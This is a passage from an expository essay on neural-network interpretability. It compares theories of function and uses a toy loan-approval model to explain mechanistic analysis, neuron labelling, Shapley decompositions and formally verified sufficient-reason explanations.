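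Later philosophers have not settled the matter. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues against Cummins that a structure's function can help explain why it is there, even in evolved organisms. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that explanations of how bodies and brains work rely on two notions of function, neither of which is the one Cummins originally defined.

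### Does training select for functions?

Training resembles selection in some ways. The optimisation procedure changes each weight in the direction that reduces errors on the training examples. Suppose a hidden unit happened to be slightly more active for high earners with clean records, and this improved the model's answers. The procedure would then have strengthened the weights responsible. The unit would respond as it does because responding that way reduced errors, so it could have a function under Wright's theory.

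Training rewarded agreement with the lender's past records. If those records wrongly listed some people as defaulters, training selected the unit partly for reproducing those errors, and describing its function as "finding reliable borrowers" overstates what it was selected for.

Wright's theory also makes function depend on history. Three copies of the loan model could have identical weights, the first because somebody chose them, the second because training produced them, and the third by chance at initialisation. On Cummins's theory, *u* has the same function in all three copies. On Wright's, it has its function by design in the first and by selection in the second, but has no function in the third.

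The comparison with evolution is also loose. Training usually adjusts a single network rather than a population of rivals, and the developer fixes the number of units beforehand. Some researchers treat circuits as the things that training selects. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started from this idea but came to think that it takes the hard part for granted, because its predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment.

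Researchers can establish a part's function in Cummins's sense by studying the finished network, but to establish its function in Wright's sense they need evidence about training, such as weights saved during training. Most interpretability research examines only finished networks, so its claims about what a part is for are safer when read in Cummins's sense and when they state which capacity of the network the part contributes to.

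### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for any system that processes information. The table applies them to the two loan models.

| Level | Question | Answer for the loan models |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why is that the right thing to compute? | Both approve anyone who has a guarantor or combines a high income with a clean record, because the lender wants to be repaid. |
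| Algorithmic | How does it represent information, and what steps does it take? | One joins income and credit record with AND, then adds the guarantor with OR. The other computes "income high OR guarantor" and "no default OR guarantor", then joins them with AND. |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Weighted sums and thresholds, which run on a computer chip. |

The two models make the same decisions because (A AND B) OR G is logically equivalent to (A OR G) AND (B OR G). The mapping they share belongs to the computational level, while the role of *u*, which only the first model has, belongs to the algorithmic level.

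Marr's computational level covers both the mapping a system computes and the purpose of computing it. A trained model's purpose comes from the people who commissioned the model, and the mapping may serve that purpose badly.

### How people use functional explanations

Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, found that people tend to accept a functional explanation when they believe the function helped bring about the thing being explained. Everyday judgement is closer to Wright's account of function than to Cummins's. A reader who learns that a unit is "for" detecting defaults may conclude that someone, or the training procedure, put it there for that purpose, even if the researcher only meant that it plays this role.

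In another experiment, from Lombrozo's *Explanation and categorization* (2009), people read about invented plants and objects. One flower contained a chemical that made it bend over, and bending helped it spread its pollen. People could explain the bending by its cause (the chemical) or its function (spreading pollen). They then judged whether new flowers that had only the chemical or only the bending belonged to the same kind. Those who had explained the bending by its function gave more weight to bending and less to the chemical. Lombrozo and Gwynne's *Explanation and inference* (2014) found a similar pattern when people decided which other things would share a property. People relied more on shared functions after a functional explanation and more on shared mechanisms after a mechanistic one.

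These habits suit flowers because related flowers usually work in much the same way, but the same habits could mislead people about networks. Someone who understands the first loan model in terms of its function may expect any model that makes the same decisions to contain something like *u*, but the second model doesn't.

### Approximating the whole mapping

A person who cares only about the mapping can ignore the units and look for a simpler function that gives nearly the same outputs. For instance, the rule "approve anyone with a guarantor" agrees with the loan model on seven of the eight possible applications.

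Functional decomposition is a more systematic method. It writes the model's output as a sum:

output = average + effects of single features + effects of pairs + effects of larger groups.

If all eight combinations are equally likely, the loan model's average output is 5/8. Having a guarantor adds 3/8, and lacking one subtracts 3/8. A high income and a clean record each add 1/8, while a low income and a past default each subtract 1/8. Each pair of features adds or subtracts a further 1/8, as do all three together. For the refused applicant, the single-feature effects add up to −3/8 + 1/8 − 1/8 = −3/8, the pair effects add up to −1/8, and the three-feature effect is −1/8. The output is therefore 5/8 − 3/8 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 0, a refusal.

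The Shapley values can be computed from the same terms by dividing each group's effect equally among its features. Income receives 1/8 from its own effect, nothing from its two pairs (their effects cancel), and a third of −1/8 from the group of three. The sum is 1/12, the value obtained earlier by averaging over orders.

The decomposition is useful when the larger groups of features matter so little that analysts can leave them out. In the loan model, single features account for 11/15 (73%) of the variance in the output, and adding the pairs raises this to 14/15 (93%). Single features alone would give a high earner with a clean record and no guarantor a score of exactly 1/2, which does not decide the application either way. As with Shapley values, the amount of computation doubles with each extra feature, so in practice analysts calculate only the terms for small groups. The result is the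 same for both loan models, however many terms they calculate, because it describes only the mapping.

### Reverse-engineering modular addition

Researchers have worked out the complete algorithm that some small networks use. The best-known case is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They used 30% of the possible pairs for training. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

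The finished network had learned to treat numbers as angles:

1. It converts each number into an angle by multiplying it by w = 2πk/113, for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two angles using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

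On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, where 2 is. The network does this with five values of k at once and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that scores almost as well as the right one for one value of k usually scores much worse for another.

Nanda and colleagues found that a formula of this kind accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and that removing the frequencies it uses damaged performance. They also found that the algorithm had been forming gradually during training, long before the network's answers to new pairs improved, and that the weights storing memorised answers shrank later. Claims about function in Wright's sense require this sort of historical evidence.

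Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that not all networks add in this way. Their "Clock" networks add the angles as described above, but their "Pizza" networks average the positions of the two numbers on the circle. For 9 and 5, at 270 and 150 degrees, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling 210 gives 420, so the answer is again 2.

The two algorithms can be told apart by how certain their predictions are. When two numbers are opposite each other, such as 9 and 3, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A Pizza network's predictions are therefore less certain for numbers that are nearly opposite, and it has to rely on other frequencies for them. A Clock network's predictions are equally certain however far apart the numbers are. With the same training data, small changes in the design or the starting weights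 could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran more than one in parallel.

Cummins would find these analyses much more interesting than that of the loan model, because multiplying cosines or averaging points is a different kind of activity from adding whole numbers. They also show that the mapping does little to determine how a network computes it. The networks shared a task, data and even a circular representation, but researchers still had to look inside each one to learn which steps it took.

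### Labelling neurons and features

Nobody has worked out the full algorithm that a large language model implements. Researchers instead label the model's parts one by one, usually by looking at what activates them. Barez and colleagues trace this practice to early work on language networks in which people inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

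Language models now write most of the labels. In a method that OpenAI published in 2023, one model reads passages that activate a neuron and describes what they have in common. A model then predicts the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone, and the description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The loan model shows why accuracy would be a poor score. The unit *u* is on for two of the eight applications, and the labels "on for high earners" and "never on" both predict it correctly in six cases. The correlation is 0.58 for the first label, while "never on" gets no credit because its predictions don't vary.

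Early attempts to interpret individual neurons had discouraging results. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the OpenAI project counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and the median neuron in the small model it studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons.

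Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then labelled these features instead of neurons, but this meant studying an approximation of the model. The evidence against neurons had also always been mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack (2023)* tested how well small groups of neurons could reveal a feature of the text. It found many features spread over combinations of neurons in early layers, but it also found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to one feature.

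Labels for neurons have since become much better at prediction. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents ran experiments on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described them. A second model that saw only a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, the substitution repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

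The figure for random text is the least impressive of these, because a vague label such as "about American states" would often pass that test for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. The simulation is stricter because it tests whether the description preserves what the rest of the network uses from the neuron.

What activates a neuron may also be a poor guide to what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John". It does so in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John. In Cummins's terms, such a description covers when a part acts but omits what it contributes.

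### When removing a part changes little

Removing a part of a network can give a misleading picture of what it contributes, because other parts may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that a later attention layer often compensated. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when an earlier layer was missing. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit compensate similarly.

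Suppose a layer adds 2 points to the right answer's score. If researchers remove it, a later layer adds 1.5 points more than before, so the score falls by only half a point. If they measured only this fall, they would credit the layer with a quarter of what it normally contributes. To avoid this error, they can measure the layer's direct effect on the score, or hold the later layers at their usual activations while removing the earlier one.

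Whether the later layer's function is to serve as a backup depends on the theory of function. On Wright's theory, this would make sense for networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off units at random, because the training rewards networks that can cope with missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in models trained without dropout. Training could not have selected those models for compensating for a removed layer unless the earlier layer sometimes failed on ordinary text. On Cummins's theory, the later layer can be a backup relative to the model's capacity to withstand damage, but it may not have that function relative to the model's ordinary capacity to recall facts.

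### Does a neuron have one job?

A part can also have several functions. Cummins notes that a worker on a production line that makes several products may use an ability that matters for one product but not for another. Suppose the lender gives the loan model a second output, which lowers the offered interest rate whenever *u* is on. The unit then has two functions, one in approving loans and one in pricing them, although it still detects the same thing.

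A public dispute arose in late 2026 over how many neurons have several unrelated functions. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped establish the older view, now argues that neurons are mostly understandable as they are. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron with one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative therefore counts as two poles with one function each.

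Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The finished neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who didn't know this history. Cammarata also retrained an old image model with an improved design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the old model's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after retraining.

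The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or several depends on how weak an activation one counts and how broadly one defines a job. In a few samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons' strong activations did not look like arbitrary mixtures.

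Shone and Dunlap reached a related conclusion in November 2026 by examining what each neuron adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, so this result doesn't show that each neuron has only one function. Functions are also hard to count. The neuron for "John" always promotes the same name, but it helps the model recall both a fact about software and a fact about the Bible.

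They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that finetuning, a later round of training on a narrower task, reuses functions that neurons already had. A neuron might therefore exist because of one effect it had during the original training, and now be used for a different effect.

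Other researchers have questioned how widely these results apply. Tigges and colleagues' evidence that few neurons matter at any moment came from a single model, in which they could switch off the weakest 92% of activations and raise prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. For each token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

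That result doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate, which inneratom-ai has yet to test, but it limits what we would learn if the estimate is correct. A list of 286,000 clear labels would fall far short of explaining how those neurons together produce one word. On Cummins's theory, much of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised, which a list of parts leaves out.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts that neurons may be free of superposition but expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer takes as input and adds to. If so, researchers could understand each neuron and still struggle to follow the information passed between them.

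### Does safety require functional understanding?

Páez thinks purely functional methods provide only limited understanding. He proposes using an interpretative model instead, which is a simpler model that approximates the original closely enough for the user's purpose. He would accept an explanation that is partly false if it is one a person can understand and use.

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety demands functional understanding, by which they mean understanding the organised roles of a model's parts. Their disagreement with Páez is smaller than it sounds and is mainly about the remedy, since they agree that input-output methods can't provide this understanding. They write that methods such as LIME and counterfactuals help with narrow questions, but that applying them one at a time won't add up to knowledge of how the whole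 system works. Only that knowledge lets people anticipate what the system will do in untested situations.

Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They say ordinary reliability testing wouldn't have predicted this, and an attribution that highlighted the label wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the inside of the network found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to understand. A similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner could be dangerous.

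The two loan models illustrate the argument on a small scale. Suppose the lender has only ever entered 0 or 1 in each field, and now begins to enter probabilities. An application arrives with 0.3 for a high income, 0.3 for a guarantor and 0 for a past default.

- In the first model, *u* receives 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, below its threshold of 0.5, and stays off. The final sum is 0 + 0.3, so the model refuses.
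- In the second model, let one unit add income and guarantor, and the other add guarantor and (1 − default), each with a threshold of 0.5. The sums are 0.6 and 1.3. Both units switch on, and the model approves.

No test on the original eight applications could have revealed this difference. No simplified model fitted to those eight decisions would predict both results, but someone who knows how the units work can. Anyone who thought of entering fractions could also have found the difference by running the models. An account of the parts adds a reason to try that test, which may be its greatest value for systems with too many possible inputs to check.

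Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes three steps for building such an account. Researchers decompose a network into relevant parts, identify what each part does, and put the parts back together to see whether they produce the behaviour. The modular-addition studies completed all three steps, but work on large models has made most progress with the first two.

Kästner and Crook concede that their approach takes far more time and labour than single methods, and the time and labour required have influenced what laboratories attempt. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks down fully into understandable components, but over the past year has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. In much of that work, researchers investigate particular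 incidents to find out what a model was representing when it misbehaved. They can sometimes do this without knowing the function of most of the network, though the answer may not help much in predicting a different kind of failure.

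## When does an output follow provably from a few features?

Someone who knows the loan model's rule can prove that it refuses everyone with a past default and no guarantor. Such a proof resembles the deductive-nomological explanations that Hempel and Oppenheim described in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948).

### Explanation as deduction

One of their examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Facts about the thermometer and laws about heat together imply that this will happen. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for such an explanation:

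1. The description of the event follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include general laws, and the deduction needs them.
3. Observation or experiment could test the premises.
4. The premises are true.

On this view, explanation and prediction have the same logical form. They differ only in whether we already know that the event happened.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts the best-known objection, which concerns a flagpole. One can deduce the length of the pole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and this explains the shadow. One can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. A valid deduction can also rest on an irrelevant fact, as when one deduces that a man won't become pregnant from the fact that he takes birth-control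 pills.

Both problems can arise with the loan model if its rule is used as the law. Suppose the model approved someone who has no guarantor. It follows that this person has no past default, but the approval doesn't explain why they never defaulted. Logic alone does not exclude such cases, so one must again rely on the order in which a machine computes, and allow only deductions from inputs to outputs.

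The refused applicant's income is as irrelevant as the pills. As in Strevens's account, the remedy is to remove every premise the deduction doesn't need.

### Sufficient reasons

Let f be a model and x an input. A set S of features is sufficient for the output if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that agrees with x on the features in S.

The values of these features are a sufficient reason if S is also minimal, meaning that removing any feature from S breaks the guarantee.

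Computer scientists have several names for this notion. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call it a prime-implicant explanation. In logic, an implicant of a formula is a combination of values that guarantees the formula is true, and it is prime if dropping any value would break that guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, start from abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation, so others call it an abductive explanation. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call it a "sufficient reason". *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) treats the terms as equivalent.

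The refusal has exactly one sufficient reason, the past default together with the missing guarantor. Neither is enough alone, because the model approves people with a default who have a guarantor, and high earners with clean records who have no guarantor.

Other decisions have several sufficient reasons. For example, an applicant may have a high income, a clean record and a guarantor. The guarantor alone ensures approval, and so do the high income and clean record together. Both reasons are minimal, although one has fewer features.

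### Finding a reason by deletion

Ignatiev and colleagues find a sufficient reason by trying to delete features one at a time. The method needs a verifier, a program that either proves a claim about a model's outputs or finds an input that violates it.

1. Start with every feature fixed at the applicant's value.
2. Free one feature, and ask the verifier whether any values of the free features would change the output.
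3. If none would, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

For the refused loan, this takes three queries.

| Feature tested | Can the output change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income | No. With a default and no guarantor, the model refuses at any income. | Leave it free |
| Past default | Yes. A high earner with a clean record gets approval. | Fix it again |
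| No guarantor | Yes. Adding a guarantor brings approval. | Fix it again |

One pass through the features is enough, because a feature that is needed for the guarantee now will still be needed after other features become free. But the order in which features are tested can affect the result. For the applicant with a guarantor, high income and a clean record, testing the guarantor first produces the two-feature reason, and testing it last produces the one-feature reason.

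To let a solver reason about a network, Ignatiev and colleagues translate each hidden unit into constraints. A unit in their networks computes a weighted sum a, then outputs a if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They write

a = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0,

and add a yes-or-no variable that forces either y or s to be zero. The unit's output is then y. The solver looks for values that satisfy all these constraints and change the prediction. If no such values exist, the feature can stay free. A network with k units can have up to 2ᵏ patterns of units being on and off, so the search can take a long time.

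### How reasons and counterfactuals fit together

Whenever a feature has to stay fixed, the verifier returns an input that gets a different output. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) point out in *VeriX* that these inputs are counterfactuals, so a search for a sufficient reason also produces one for each feature in the reason, without extra computation. These counterfactuals may also change features that the search has already freed, so they aren't always the smallest changes that would alter the output.

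A sufficient reason guarantees the output as long as none of its features change. Any change that flips the output must therefore alter at least one feature in every sufficient reason. Clearing the default does this for the refused applicant, and so does adding a guarantor.

The approved applicant has a guarantor, a high income and a clean record. The guarantor alone is sufficient for approval, and so are the high income and clean record together. To reverse the decision, a change must remove at least one feature from each of these two reasons. The minimal changes are therefore to lose the guarantor and the high income, or to lose the guarantor and the clean record.

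Conversely, a sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every minimal change, because otherwise someone could change the output without altering any feature in the reason. One can therefore calculate all the reasons from all the minimal changes, or vice versa.

Ignatiev and colleagues use this relationship to find a smallest sufficient reason. Their algorithm picks the smallest set of features that overlaps with every change found so far, then uses the verifier to check whether the set is sufficient. If it isn't, the verifier's counterexample supplies another change that the next set must also overlap with. No sufficient set is smaller than the first one that passes the check.

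*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) also defines necessary reasons, which are conditions that, if broken, change either the decision or the reason for it. For the approved applicant, they are "guarantor or high income" and "guarantor or no default". These happen to be the conditions that the two hidden units of the second loan model detect.

The qualification about a different reason matters for some models. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that outputs yes if X, Y and Z are all true, or if only Z is true. When all three are true, changing any one of them changes the output to no. Changing both X and Y keeps the output at yes, but the reason is now that only Z is true.

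### What one reason can hide

Darwiche and Hirth show that the full list of reasons for one decision can expose bias elsewhere in a model. They imagine a college that admits applicants who pass an entrance exam and meet at least one of four conditions: a high grade average, work experience, an earlier application or a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich hometown, but she has no work experience and is applying for the first time. Her admission has two sufficient reasons, "exam and grades" and "exam and hometown".

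A different hometown would not have changed Susan's result. But the reason that includes her hometown is minimal, so passing the exam is not enough on its own. There must be some applicant whom the college would admit if they came from a rich town and reject if they did not.

Someone who receives only the explanation "exam and grades" learns nothing about this. Wu and colleagues suggest that their method could reveal a medical model's reliance on skin tone by including skin tone in an explanation, but that would happen only if the search happened to return a reason containing it. A regulator looking for bias should request all the reasons, or use the verifier to check directly whether changing the protected feature alone can ever change the output.

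### The conflict with Shapley values

The refused applicant's income has a Shapley value of +1/12, although it belongs to no sufficient reason and no minimal change. Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue from cases of this kind that Shapley values are a poor guide to which features matter. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise.
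2. A measure of importance should not rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.
3. Shapley values sometimes do.
4. Ranking features by their Shapley values can therefore mislead people about a decision.

When all eight combinations of features are equally common, income has the smallest value, so the loan model gives no example of a wrong ranking. But in the earlier case where only 10% of applicants have a guarantor, income has a larger value (about +0.12) than the missing guarantor (about −0.08), even though income is irrelevant. The sufficient reason is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common any feature is.

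The usual defence is that Shapley values and sufficient reasons describe different things. Income's positive Shapley value correctly reflects its effect on the average output, whereas a sufficient reason describes what guarantees the output, and a high income does not help guarantee a refusal.

This defence works for anyone who reads Shapley values as shares of a difference from the average, but it doesn't help a lender who tells applicants that the largest values are the main reasons for their refusal, which is the practice the argument challenges.

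One can apply Shapley's formula to another game, in which a set of features scores 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. For the refused loan, the default and the missing guarantor then receive 1/2 each and income receives 0, so the disagreement isn't about the formula itself either.

### How hard are reasons to compute?

The answer depends on the type of model. For a linear classifier, *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives an algorithm that finds a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the output, in little more time than it takes to sort the features.

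To see why this is easy, suppose a lender awards 4 points for a high income, 2 for a clean record and 1 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with more than 2.5. An applicant with all three has 7 points, a margin of 4.5 over the threshold. Letting the guarantor and the clean record vary puts only 3 points at risk, so the high income alone guarantees approval. In general, one lets features vary in order of how many points could be lost, starting with the fewest, and stops before the total possible loss reaches the margin.

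| Model | Finding one sufficient reason | Finding a smallest one |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Easy | Easy |
| Decision tree | Easy | NP-hard |
| Neural network | One verifier query per feature, each of which can be very slow | Harder still, with exponentially many queries in the worst case |

*On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) is the source of the result for one reason in a decision tree, and also notes that a single decision by a tree can have exponentially many reasons. Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared model classes in 2020 and found that computing a smallest reason is NP-hard for trees. By this measure, linear models are much easier to explain than trees, though people often consider the two equally interpretable.

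Wu and colleagues note that answering a verifier's query is NP-complete for networks with units like those described above. Finding a smallest reason belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder than NP, because it requires searching through many sets of features, and checking even one set is hard.

Restricting a network's design can make the task easier. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature and adds the networks' outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents a method that needs only logarithmically many queries for such a model, each concerning one of the small networks.

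### How large a network can these methods handle?

Shih and colleagues avoided repeated queries by converting a whole classifier into a decision diagram, a branching chart that gives the same answer as the classifier on every input. Their classifier predicted the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes with 91% accuracy, and its diagram had 630 nodes. For one Republican, they found 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest of which contained nine votes. But a diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features.

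Ignatiev and colleagues worked directly with networks that had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On tables with 9 to 32 features, they could usually find a reason in under a second. For networks that distinguished images of two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, finding a reason took an average of 53 seconds, and the reason included 64% of the 784 pixels. They could not find a smallest reason for any image within an hour.

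VeriX handles larger networks, including convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters across an image. Its guarantee is weaker: the output stays the same as long as no free pixel changes by more than a set amount, ε. It starts by testing the pixels that least affect the model's confidence, which reduced the average explanation of a digit to 181 pixels, from 294 when pixels were tested in random order.

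*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) is faster because it frees many pixels at once. It computes linear bounds on the network's output and uses them to calculate the most that each pixel could contribute towards another label. If the combined contributions of a batch can't change the prediction, it frees the whole batch.

Features that each pass a separate test cannot necessarily be freed together. The applicant with a guarantor, a high income and a clean record would still get the loan after losing either the guarantor or the high income, but not after losing both.

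| Study | Task | Change allowed per pixel | Average length | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | Two digits | Any | about 500 pixels | 53 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues | Digits | 5% | 181 pixels | 175 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues | Traffic signs | 0.5% | 357 pixels | 854 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, convolutional network | Digits | 5% | 114 pixels | 34 seconds |
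| Boumazouza and colleagues, convolutional network | Traffic signs | 1% | 322 pixels | 138 seconds |

The studies used different networks and computers, so the table shows only roughly how much the methods have improved. Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME more directly with VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX. With a final exact check, FAME was faster on all four networks, though on one by only about 1%. Its explanations were shorter than VeriX+'s for three networks but longer for the fourth, at 333 pixels compared with 313.

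Without the final check, FAME took only 5 to 9 seconds per image, and its explanations were almost as short. These explanations still guarantee the output but may contain unnecessary pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

These networks are still tiny compared with a large language model. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* acknowledges that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models and often have time limits and small numerical tolerances. A time limit usually makes an explanation longer, because the search keeps any feature it could not prove irrelevant. A numerical error is more serious because it could make the guarantee false.

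### Are the explanations too long?

Few people would find a list of 181 pixels helpful, but its length is partly due to how the networks work. Wu and colleagues found that the explanation of a handwritten "2" included dark background pixels as well as the digit's strokes, because white pixels in those places could have made it a "0" or a "3". An explanation that showed only the strokes would be easier to read but would not guarantee the answer.

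In Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments, searching for a smallest reason took much longer and reduced the average length only from 11.4 features to 9.4 on hepatitis data and from 5.2 to 4.9 on breast cancer data.

The order in which features are tested for deletion can affect how useful an explanation is to a reader. When Ignatiev and colleagues tested an image's pixels from top to bottom, the explanation consisted mostly of pixels from the bottom. It was logically correct but didn't help explain why the network classified the image as a 1 or a 3. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave more natural explanations.

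A reason can also be more informative without being shorter. Suppose the lender recorded credit history as clean, late payments or default, and the model treated the last two alike. "Default and no guarantor" would be needlessly specific, because "late payments or default, and no guarantor" also guarantees refusal. *Logic for Explainable AI* calls such weaker conditions general sufficient reasons.

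We can also accept a high probability instead of a guarantee. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a set of feature values that makes the same output highly likely, whatever the remaining values are. If 10% of applicants have a guarantor, independently of their other features, a past default leads to refusal 90% of the time. Someone content with 90% could give the default as the whole explanation. But if half of applicants had guarantors, the probability would be only 50%, so a probabilistic reason depends on the population, as a Shapley value does.

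Wu and colleagues tested anchors by combining each one with parts of other images. With 1,000 combinations per image, the output stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit anchors and 15 of 100 traffic-sign anchors. This is a severe test, because an anchor is only meant to preserve the output with high probability. One that did so in 99.9% of cases would pass 1,000 independent trials only 37% of the time. However, only 23 of the traffic-sign anchors passed even 100 trials, so many of them must have failed more than 0.1% of the time.

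### Which inputs should the guarantee cover?

The definition of a sufficient reason covers every combination of feature values, including some that could never occur. An explanation can therefore include features that are needed only for impossible cases. Suppose that nobody with a past default can find a guarantor. A default then guarantees refusal for every real applicant, but the sufficient reason still includes the missing guarantor, because the definition also covers applicants with both a default and a guarantor.

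*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) therefore requires the guarantee to hold only for possible inputs. It proves that every reason that holds for all inputs contains a possibly shorter one that holds for all possible inputs. In this example, "past default and no guarantor" shrinks to "past default".

The shorter reason combines a fact about the model with a fact about the world, so the flagpole problem arises again. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that copies one input and ignores another that always matches it. The ignored input's value would count as a sufficient reason for the output. A restricted reason is useful for predicting what will happen to real applicants, but one needs the unrestricted version to find out which inputs the model uses.

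Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels are possible in an image, so VeriX covers only inputs close to the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines its explanations the same way. The approach also works for models that output a number. For a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line, Wu and colleagues found pixels that keep the estimate within a chosen margin.

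The explanation depends on the choice of ε. For one image of a "0", more and more pixels became irrelevant as Wu and colleagues reduced the allowed change from 100% to 5%. At 1%, every pixel was irrelevant, so the explanation was empty. The empty explanation proves that no change of that size can alter the answer, but doesn't identify what made the network answer "0". Wu and colleagues suggest showing how the explanation varies with ε, so users can choose a value that suits their purpose.

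### What the proof leaves out

A sufficient reason depends only on the mapping from inputs to outputs. Shih and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the same analysis applies however a developer built the classifier. But it also means sufficient reasons, like counterfactuals and attributions, cannot distinguish the two loan models.

We can recover some of the missing information by also finding sufficient reasons for the values of the hidden units. In the first loan model, a past default is enough to keep *u* off, and if *u* is off and there is no guarantor, that is enough for refusal. In the second, the default and the missing guarantor together keep the "no default OR guarantor" unit off, which is enough for refusal whatever the value of the other unit. The two proofs have the same premises and conclusion, but their intermediate steps differ because they follow the steps of different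 models.

For a real network, a verifier also has to account for the hidden units to prove its guarantee. The proof may be a long series of inequalities and cases that a computer can check but that gives a person little idea of how the network works.

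## Can knowledge of the mechanism shorten a proof about the model?

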